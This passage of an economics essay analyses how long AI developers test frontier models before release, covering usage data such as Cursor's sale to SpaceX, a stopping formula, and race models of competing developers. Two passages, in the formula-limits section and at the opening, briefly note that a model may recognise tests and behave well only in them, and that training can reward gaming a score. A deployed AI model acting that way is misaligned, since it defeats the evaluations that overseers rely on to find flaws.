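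Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this sort of gaming easier to catch, because people who need working code will complain, whereas a simulation just records a higher score. That is true of failures users can see, but they are less likely to report code that works and has a hidden security flaw. Data collection, training and the test before each update must also all fit within a five-hour cycle, so the test can't resemble the weeks of testing that precede a new frontier model.

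Faster cycles may not suit the next generation of agents. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. An agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often, but that feedback covers the whole result and is easier to interpret.

### What SpaceX paid for

A deal between Cursor and SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, gave a rare public price for a business with this kind of data. In April, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. In June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor.

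SpaceX had to describe the Cursor deal to investors before selling shares to the public, so its stated reasons are on record. In its *S-1/A*, the filing for that sale, the company called the records of Cursor's users "valuable developer interaction data". It listed the prompts programmers write, their rounds of revision and their decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX expected this data to improve the training of Grok, its family of models. It said coding data is especially useful because the feedback is fast and a computer can often check whether the code works.

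The $60 billion price covered more than Cursor's data. SpaceX also wanted to put its models in front of Cursor's customers, and Cursor wanted SpaceX's computing power. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) quoted the company on Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers". A filing like SpaceX's is more reliable than a press release because investors can sue over false statements in it, but SpaceX described only what it expected from training and did not estimate how much the data would improve Grok.

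On 8 July the two companies released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division, now called SpaceXAI, said the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives scores for a later model, Grok 4.7, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on eight tests. Grok scored lower on five and higher on three. If Cursor's data gave Grok a large advantage, it should be clearest in coding. Grok was one point ahead on one coding test, DeepSWE, but it scored 46.3% to Fable's 51.8% on CursorBench and 37.6% to Fable's 57.9% on a test of long command-line tasks. The data may still have helped, since Grok might have done worse without it. Grok 4.7 improved a good deal on Grok 4.6, but it also had a larger base model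 and a longer training run, so the scores don't show how much the data contributed.

A company that buys a product for its usage data must keep the product's users to keep collecting that data. Cursor, which SpaceX acquired, had let its customers choose among several companies' models. OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Customers who preferred OpenAI's models would have a reason to leave, and if they did, Cursor would lose the records of their work as well as their payments.

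### Whose data developers may use

Developers have less training data than their user numbers suggest, because they have promised not to train on much of what users do. Anthropic sought to loosen its own limits in August 2025. Until then, it had generally not trained on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asked users of its free and personal paid plans to allow training on their new chats and coding sessions, with the permission switched on by default. Anthropic would keep the data for five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they did not. The company said the data would improve its models' safety, coding and reasoning.

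The change did not apply to business, government or education plans, or to companies that build on Claude through its programming interface. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI and Google could train on consumers' chats unless people changed a setting, but both excluded their main business products by default. OpenAI had stopped training on data from its programming interface by default in March 2023. Business customers are among the most valuable, and some stay for a long time, but winning one a week earlier adds little to the data a developer can train on.

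SpaceXAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), last updated in August, that it may train on people's interactions with Grok, subject to their settings and opt-outs. The extra data for Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of Grok 4.5, included anonymized records of work in Cursor. SpaceXAI also continues to refine the model on new data after release.

Cursor lets users choose whether it may train on their data. According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview* (2026), which quotes the company's terms as of September, Cursor does not train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on, but may train on their prompts, code and actions in the editor when it is off. The company's October privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), rules out training on what users type unless they have explicitly agreed or another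 exception applies. Presumably Cursor treats switching Privacy Mode off as agreement.

Users also have to trust that a product takes only what the terms allow. In July a researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, was sending customers' entire code repositories, which could include passwords and other credentials, to the company's cloud storage. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The incident gives businesses another reason to insist that their data be excluded from training, though it doesn't show that the company trained on the code.

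### How much a developer can learn without users

Developers can pay people to do some of what users do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But most of the prompts came from customers who were already using OpenAI's models, so the company still relied on real use to learn what to teach the model.

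Developers now buy and generate data on a much larger scale. SpaceXAI lists paid tutors, licensed collections and text written by its own earlier models among the sources for Grok 4.5. For coding and mathematics, developers can also set problems whose answers a computer can check, so no user has to judge the result. Cursor used large groups of AI agents to build and test such problems for Grok 4.5, and reported that some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. So even the company that is perhaps the fastest in the industry at using user data to improve its models did not rely on that data alone for its most capable model.

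The strongest counter-evidence is that some developers did well with fewer users or less permission to train on their data. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, three months before it asked to train on ordinary consumer chats, and the model gained one of the most loyal groups of customers on OpenRouter. A year later Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 still set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known to the public at the time, released R1 in January 2025 and matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. It had trained R1 largely on problems with checkable answers.

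These examples show that a developer can build a frontier model without having the most users, but usage data could still be valuable. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined problems, for which synthetic data can most easily replace usage data. Usage data should help more with skills that benchmarks measure badly, such as interpreting vague requests or interrupting at the right time. Anthropic also had many programmers as customers, and could learn from their complaints and purchases even when it could not train on their code.

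If a developer already has a product on sale, delaying a new model by a week barely interrupts the collection of usage data. The older model stays in use and keeps producing records, and staff are often already trying the new one. The developer does lose a week of the public's reactions to the new model. If it already had 50 weeks of comparable records, a 51st would reduce the random error in its measurements by about 1%, since that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Finding rare failures is a better reason to want the extra week of use. If a model performs a million tasks a day and one task in ten million goes wrong in a particular way, a week of use has about an even chance of revealing the problem.

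Developers lose the most from delaying release when the product is of a new kind, because no earlier usage records exist and they may learn the most from the first weeks of data. Testers also lack these records, so they have to guess which situations to test.

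## How one developer weighs another week of testing

Another week of testing adds to the losses from delay, but it gives testers another chance to find a serious flaw before the public does. That chance usually shrinks as testing goes on, because the easiest flaws to find turn up first. At some point, the losses from another week of delay outweigh the harm that the extra testing is likely to prevent. Mathematicians call choosing that point a stopping problem.

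### A formula for the release date

Suppose a new model may have one serious flaw, and the developer can fix it at no extra cost if testers find it. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw exists when testing starts, *k* the weekly rate at which testing finds it, *L* the developer's loss if it releases the model with the flaw, and *c* the weekly cost of delay. After *t* weeks, the chance that the flaw exists and nobody has found it is *p*e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. A developer that plans to release after *t* weeks therefore has an expected cost of

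*ct* + *pL*e<sup>−*kt*</sup>

Each further week adds *c* to this cost, while testing reduces the second term at a rate of *kpL*e<sup>−*kt*</sup> a week. The total is lowest when that rate has fallen to *c*, which gives the best release time:

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpL*/*c*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *kpL* is smaller than *c*, the result is negative and the developer does best to release at once.

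The following numbers are invented and show only how the formula behaves. Let *p* be 0.1, *L* be $2 billion, and *k* be 0.25 a week, which gives testers about a 22% chance of finding a hidden flaw in any given week. In the first row, delay costs $10 million a week. In the second, the value of being first and of usage data raises that cost to $40 million. The third row replaces the developer's loss from the flaw with society's, here $10 billion.

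| Whose costs | Loss from the flaw | Weekly cost of delay | Best testing time | Chance of a flaw at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, low cost of delay | $2 billion | $10 million | 6.4 weeks | 2% |
| Developer, high cost of delay | $2 billion | $40 million | 0.9 weeks | 8% |
| Society | $10 billion | $10 million | 12.9 weeks | 0.4% |

If each week of testing costs the developer $10 million, testing for 6.4 weeks leaves it about $96 million better off than releasing immediately. At $40 million a week, the best plan leaves it only about $4 million better off, so it has almost no financial reason to test. At $50 million a week, it would release immediately.

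The chance of a flaw at release is *c*/(*kL*) whenever the developer tests at all, so quadrupling the loss from each week of delay quadruples that chance. Doubling *k* halves it, but can make testing longer or shorter. If the developer in the second row doubled *k* to 0.5, it would test for 1.8 weeks instead of 0.9, and the chance of a flaw would fall from 8% to 4%. In the first row, doubling *k* would also halve the chance of a flaw, but it would shorten testing to 4.6 weeks. A short testing period is therefore weak evidence of poor testing unless we also know how much the testers can find in a week.

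### Why society would wait longer

The $2 billion in the example is what the flaw would cost the developer in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. Other people may lose much more. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

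*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that risk a security breach by deploying AI, represents society's expected damage as (1 + *e*)*pL*, where *e* is the loss to outsiders for each dollar the company loses. In the example above, *e* is 4. In the study's model, a company can deploy less AI than it would without the security risk and still deploy more than is best for society. A developer that visibly delays a release for safety reasons may likewise not delay it long enough.

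Some of the harm to others also hurts the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies, and finds that the provider can gain from spending on safety even if accidents don't directly harm its reputation. This suggests that *L* can include more than damage to the developer's reputation, but not that it includes all of outsiders' losses.

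Society's loss should also include only the harm that a release adds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which studies models whose weights anyone can download, measures how long withholding a model delays each kind of user. An attacker who already has a good substitute loses little time when a developer holds its model back, so the extra testing protects the public less than one would expect from the model's abilities alone.

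Delay also costs the developer more than it costs society. Suppose $30 million of the developer's $40 million weekly loss is business that goes to a rival. For society that is mostly a transfer, and only the other $10 million is a real loss. The developer in the second row releases 12 weeks earlier than would be best for society. About 6.4 weeks of that gap come from harm that falls on others, and about 5.5 from gains that the developer takes from rivals. Its early release leaves society with an expected loss of $800 million from the flaw. Testing for 12.9 weeks would have reduced that loss to $40 million, and the extra 12 weeks of delay would have cost society about $120 million.

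Usage data is harder to classify. If people use a rival's product during the week, the rival collects similar records and society loses little. If the product is of a new kind, nobody collects such records, and the delay postpones something useful.

However, delay could cost society more than it costs the developer, because people often value a product at more than they pay for it. In the example, if a week's delay cost society $50 million, the best testing time for society would be 6.4 weeks, the same as for the developer in the first row. With *p* and *k* fixed, only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters, so a developer tests too little only if its ratio is lower than society's.

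Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the case against delay much further. Counting only the interests of people alive now, he compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But his argument is about postponing a technology that might greatly extend people's lives. Users lose much less when one company postpones its next model by a few weeks, because they still have the previous version and rivals' models.

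### What older work on software found

Software engineers have used almost the same formula since 1980, when Okumoto and Goel worked out when to stop testing a program. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give their result as

*t*\* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>)/*c*<sub>3</sub>)

The program has *a* faults on average, and testing finds each at rate *b*. Fixing a fault costs *c*<sub>1</sub> before release and *c*<sub>2</sub> after it, and testing costs *c*<sub>3</sub> per unit of time. The number of faults replaces *p*, and the extra cost of a late repair replaces *L*. Many of these models left out lost sales. August and Niculescu (2013) report in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that later models added them.

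Nagaraju and Fiondella tested how well the rule works when a company applies it during testing, without knowing what it will find later. They used records of 397 faults from a real project and assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 after it. As the faults came in, they kept re-estimating *a* and *b*. A company following the rule would have released after 30,500 units of testing time, but in hindsight the best time was 79,397. Releasing that early would have cost about 21% more than releasing at the best time. Waiting for another 20 updates, or 10,000 units of time, would have cut the excess to about 5%.

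This was a single project, and the calculation assumed that testers had found every fault by the end. Still, the rule produced a large error under fairly good conditions, with data on hundreds of faults. A developer worried about one rare and catastrophic flaw has far less data to use.

Software companies can also repair a product after selling it. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled a company that chooses when to release and how much to invest in later repairs, or patches. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people install it or a million, so a company with a large market has more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them afterwards. Investing more in patching allows it to release earlier.

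In the worked example, suppose the developer could prevent 80% of its loss by fixing the flaw soon after release. *L* would fall from $2 billion to $400 million and *kpL* would equal the $10 million weekly cost of delay, so the developer's best testing time would drop from 6.4 weeks to zero. If the fix also prevented 80% of everyone else's loss, society's best testing time would fall from 12.9 weeks to 6.4.

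The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) found that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which is the opposite of the result in the worked example. This is likely because the monopolist can't charge buyers for everything they gain from having the product sooner, so it loses less from delay than society does. Bugs in ordinary software also mostly hurt the people who bought it, who can consider the risk when they decide what to pay. A frontier model can hurt people who never used it, and its developer usually has rivals. In the 2003 version of the paper, when two companies compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would.

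Most people use frontier models on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, which makes repairs easier. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compared vendors that host their own software with vendors whose customers run it themselves. In the paper's model, a vendor that hosts its software does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them, even though it pays more of the cost of defects. A higher *L* by itself always lengthens testing in the stopping formula, but hosting also changes the rest of the business.

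Fixing problems after release also works less well if the company is slow. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled vendors that learn of a security flaw in a product already on sale, and found that the vendors typically issue the patch later than is best for society. A developer that plans on quick repairs may therefore have less reason to make them quickly once the model is out.

Users can help find the flaws. August and Niculescu point out that testers often can't reproduce customers' errors, because these depend on each customer's combination of software and settings. In 2002 Microsoft said that automatic error reports had helped it fix 29% of the errors involving the operating system and its applications in an update to Windows XP. August and Niculescu show that better reporting can sometimes make a later release more profitable, even though it helps find bugs after release. In their model,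 a bug costs the company less if customers discover it soon after release, when there are few of them, than if it remains while the number of users grows.

### Releases that are hard to reverse

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) treats each release as an option, a right to act now or later. A company that acts gives up the chance to wait and learn more, so it should act only when the gain covers both that loss and the direct cost. In his model, the company's technical and reputational standing drifts up and down, partly at random. The company can respond with a cheap patch, such as a small adjustment to the current model, or an expensive "pivot", such as a new base model.

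The best policy is for the company to issue a patch when its standing falls to a lower trigger point, pivot when its standing rises to an upper one, and wait in between. Higher fixed costs move the triggers further apart, so the company waits longer and makes bigger changes when it does act. Buhai argues that this explains why AI companies alternate between quiet periods, runs of small updates and occasional major releases. He describes how to test the idea with companies' release notes and evaluations, but leaves the data work for later.

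Buhai's model supports testing a new base model for longer than a small update, since a bad update is cheaper to undo. It is less useful for deciding how long to test. His measure of welfare adds up the value to the company and its buyers but leaves out harm to anyone else. Reversibility in his model also concerns the product, and means how cheaply a new owner could undo a change to it after the company defaults on its debts. He proposes that an outside body certify how quickly and cleanly a company can roll a release back.

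Rolling back a model stops further harm but doesn't undo what has already happened. If a flaw causes a little damage every day, a company that can withdraw the model within an hour has a much smaller *L* and can reasonably test for less time. But if someone has already used the model to steal medical records, withdrawing it doesn't reverse the theft. A company also can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because other people have copies. Certified rollback could make matters worse if a developer used it to justify shorter testing for permanent harms.

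Permanent harm also makes waiting more valuable than the stopping formula suggests. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires wider use of a technology, from learning by waiting, which reveals dangers that become visible only with time. If wider use is irreversible, going slowly preserves the option to stop if the technology proves dangerous. The company in their model values that option less than society does if it doesn't bear all the harm from a dangerous technology, or if it collects an outsized share of the gains from a safe one.

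Delay can reduce harm even if testers find nothing more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that first gives a new model only to people who defend computer systems, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The developer weighs the benefit to defenders against a weekly cost of delay, and the best head start gets shorter as that cost rises. For Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best head start of 24 weeks. They did not measure the cost of delay behind this figure, but tried a range of values and chose one for which the best head start was neither zero nor the longest possible. They also assume that the developer gives full weight to defenders' losses, though a company that bears only part of those losses might give them less.

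### Where the formula fails

Nobody knows *k* for a frontier model, and the best testing time rises and then falls as *k* increases. With the first row's other numbers, the formula gives no testing when *k* is 0.05, a maximum of about 7.4 weeks when it is 0.14, and 3 weeks when it is 1. This happens because very poor tests aren't worth the delay and very good ones finish quickly. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes the same pattern in Bostrom's work, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch and only rates in between justify a long wait.

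A developer with poor tests could therefore use the formula to justify skipping them, although it could also pay for better ones or decide not to release the model at all. The formula excludes that last option because it assumes a release and finds only the cheapest date for it, even if the remaining risk exceeds the product's total value.

Gan (2026) meets the same difficulty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In his scenario for a future period of very fast AI progress, safety research must cut the monthly risk of catastrophe by a factor of about 57 before the final model is acceptable. That takes at least 17.2 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, and the limit is 30 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the company would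 miss the limit. The inputs are forecasters' judgements, so the scenario mainly shows how much the outcome can depend on the unknown productivity of safety research.

The chance of a flaw, *p*, is just as uncertain. If one employee thinks it is 10% and another thinks it is 1%, then by the formula the first should test for 6.4 weeks and the second should release today. Both could defend their estimates, because a new model has no record of failures from which to calculate *p*.

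Testing may also stop finding flaws while some remain. The formula assumes that testers would eventually find any flaw, but a model that recognises tests may never misbehave in one. Suppose half of all serious flaws are of a kind the tests can't reveal. After 6.4 weeks of clean results, a developer unaware of this would estimate the remaining risk at 2%, when it was really 6%. A developer that knew would have less reason to continue, so it would do best to stop after 3.7 weeks, with a 7% risk remaining. A new kind of test might reduce that risk further, though more testing of the same kind would barely help.

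The formula also treats every loss as a sum of money, but no payment makes up for deaths. And a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own *L* stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. Laws that make developers liable for harm to others can raise *L*, but only up to that limit unless the developer has insurance or other backing.

Safety frameworks avoid part of this problem because they set an acceptable level of risk, and the developer tests until the risk falls to that level. If the level were 2%, the developer in the example would have to test for 6.4 weeks, whether delay cost it $10 million a week or $40 million. But OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk gives no number, and even with a precise limit, the testing time depends on someone's estimates of *p* and *k*. If staff under pressure to release started from a 5% chance of a flaw instead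 of 10%, they would reach the 2% limit after 3.7 weeks without breaking any rule.

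## How rivals change the choice

The stopping formula treats the weekly cost of delay as fixed, but part of that cost depends on what other developers do. In the earlier example, $30 million of the developer's $40 million weekly loss was business that went to a rival. If the rival also waited, the developer would not lose that business. Each developer therefore has to guess the other's release date before it can choose its own.

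### Moving first because the other might

Economists call it pre-emption when a company acts earlier than it would like because a rival might act first. Suppose the developer that would do best to test for 6.4 weeks has an identical rival, and whichever releases first wins an extra $50 million of business, even if it leads by only one day. If both plan to release after 6.4 weeks, either can win the $50 million by releasing one day early. The other then does better to release two days early, and so on.

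The undercutting stops at about 1.4 weeks of testing. Releasing then instead of at 6.4 weeks raises a developer's expected cost by $50 million, which cancels the gain from being first. One developer releases at 1.4 weeks, with a 7% chance of a flaw. The other has lost the prize and no longer has a reason to hurry, so it tests for the full 6.4 weeks and releases with a 2% chance of a flaw. Both end up equally well off. If the prize were more than about $96 million, the first developer would skip testing entirely.

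*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of pre-emption equalizes the gains of two competing companies in this way, though the result does not hold in general for more than two. The paper also found that both companies can instead wait and adopt the technology late if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. That cannot happen in the example, because even a one-day lead wins the full prize. Waiting would be easier if the gain grew with the length of the lead and a rival could follow within days.

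Recent frontier releases seem closer to the exception, because a developer that rushes out a similar model can expect only a short lead. ChatGPT opened a new market, so it was closer to the fixed prize. Even the belief that a rival may be about to release can make a developer hurry to release first, as it did OpenAI in 2022.

### A race with one winner

Pre-emption explains when companies move, but the example has only two companies and one fixed prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up. Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise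 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

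If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut more precautions. If every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability, and takes full precautions once Δ reaches *e*. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

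| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk here, but the effects of teams and knowledge can reverse. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of many teams is rarely weak. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. When both capability and enmity matter little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

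In all three cases the teams give up safety, and the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. But a team that stopped giving up safety while the others continued would be more likely to lose.

These assumptions overstate the pressure on an ordinary release. They give second place no value beyond the absence of a disaster, but Google's chatbot succeeded despite starting late. The more useful result is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can test for longer without being overtaken, though leads at the frontier have become short.

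### When rivals can hold back together

The teams in that race choose once and can't react to each other, but real developers can respond to what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

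*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two developers would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, each developer chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*.

There is no danger while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, never falls as that developer moves further above the threshold, and usually rises. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whichever caused it. Until then, a developer with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit proportional to e<sup>*αA* − *βB*</sup>.

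The hazard can rise as a race continues, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard *λ*<sub>eff</sub>. If the hazard were constant at this value, racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The values in the table come from one of their worked cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed of safety progress, compared with a top development speed of 1 | 0.5 |
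| *α* | How strongly a developer's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| *β* | How strongly the rival's capability lowers it | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate, which measures how much less later profits count | 3 |
| *λ*<sub>eff</sub> | Effective hazard | 0.9 |

Restraint means that both developers move at speed *g* and stay exactly on the threshold, where they face no risk. If they raced instead, each would develop faster by 1 − *g*. A developer's profit would then grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α* because of its own progress and slower by (1 − *g*)*β* because of its rival's. Restraint is therefore better for both, and the two can sustain it, if the hazard they avoid is at least as large as the growth they give up:

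*λ*<sub>eff</sub> ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a hazard of 0.9 is high enough. For each unit of profit a developer earns at the start, restraint is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*<sub>eff</sub>) = 0.345. Both developers gain 16% from restraint.

Developers may still race. If the rival will race regardless, its progress reduces a developer's profit whether or not the developer slows down, so slowing down costs the developer the full (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1 in this example. A hazard of 0.9 is too low to justify that cost. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that if the rival never slows, a developer with a small lead gets 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up, compared with 0.345 by racing.

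The two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, separate three cases. Below 0.5, only racing is stable, because if both developers show restraint, either would gain by racing while the other holds back. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. Above 1, only restraint is stable, because a developer in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. These results assume that each developer considers only the current positions, not how they came about.

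Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier if the companies share that danger. Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard above the threshold were a constant 0.9 and *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.8 and racing would no longer be stable. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would find restraint easier.

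### What rivals can see

A developer can respond to a rival's speed only if it can see the rival's progress, and companies use models internally before they release them. In a second version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, until the developer deploys it. A developer that stops holding back can race for time *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

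In the middle region, the threat of a later race prevents this only if the delay *L* is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, their formula gives about 0.61 units of time as the longest delay at which restraint holds. The units are arbitrary and can't be converted into weeks or months. Restraint fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and holds at any delay if it is above the upper one. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal progress could shorten the delay and make restraint possible in more cases.

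The July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, adds the problem of trust. In its model, developers can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both developers may continue until disaster strikes. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan. In a special case, Fudenberg and Koh also let each developer suspect that its rival will not stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm because each developer may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but very fast news makes stopping first attractive again.

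Openness helps here, but Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually raises the risk. The results differ because competitors can respond to the information in different ways. In a race where each team chooses only once, learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut precautions. Developers who can keep adjusting their speed can also slow down when they see a rival do so. Published benchmark scores show how close the race is but not whether anyone is slowing down, so they may encourage developers to cut precautions without helping them slow down together.

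### What carries over to testing time

Fudenberg and Koh model how fast companies develop more capable AI. In their models, companies don't test anything or choose release dates, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do. The condition for restraint therefore gives no estimate of how long rivals would test.

Delaying release costs a developer less if its rival delays too. In the stopping example, if the rival delayed just as long, the developer would lose $10 million a week instead of $40 million, and its best testing time would rise from 0.9 weeks to 6.4. But either company could still take business from the other by releasing early, so each would hold back only if it expected the other to notice and respond.

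Rivals can observe a model's capabilities more easily than how well it was tested. They can see when a model comes out, but not when testers first got it or how much they covered. A company could therefore wait as long as its rivals before release but do little testing in that time. System cards give some of this information, but they usually appear on the day of release, too late to affect that launch.

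In the model, developers hold back because a disaster would ruin both of them, but this applies only partly to testing before release. Most flaws that testers miss will hurt the developer, its customers or outsiders, and may send business to a rival. A catastrophe that led governments to shut down the whole industry would hurt the rival too. It is therefore more plausible that rivals would both hold back to test for catastrophic abilities than to test for everyday faults.

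Delaying a release also sets a company back less than the pause in the model does, because its research can continue. Although the delay hurts the company's public position, staff can use the new AI system and begin training the next one while testers work.

### More rivals, and why they race

Two developers can watch each other fairly easily, but more than two companies build frontier models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

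When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few companies, extra resources can go partly to safety.

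This result is about the direction of the effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much two motives contribute to racing. One is the contest for commercial leadership, and the other is that each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates for the whole industry.

Gan models three developers during a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. When they race, they use 50% for this, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximizes their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. Gan then removes the two motives one at a time.

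| What drives the developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The contest, with each counting only its share of the danger | 75% |
| The contest, with each counting all the danger it creates | 33% |
| No contest, with each counting only its share of the danger | 12% |
| A common rule, which removes both motives | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 of the possible 69 percentage points, so the contest appears to explain 91% of the gap. If he removes it second, the risk falls only from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

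The split also depends on how dangerous the period is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted danger accounts for the larger share.

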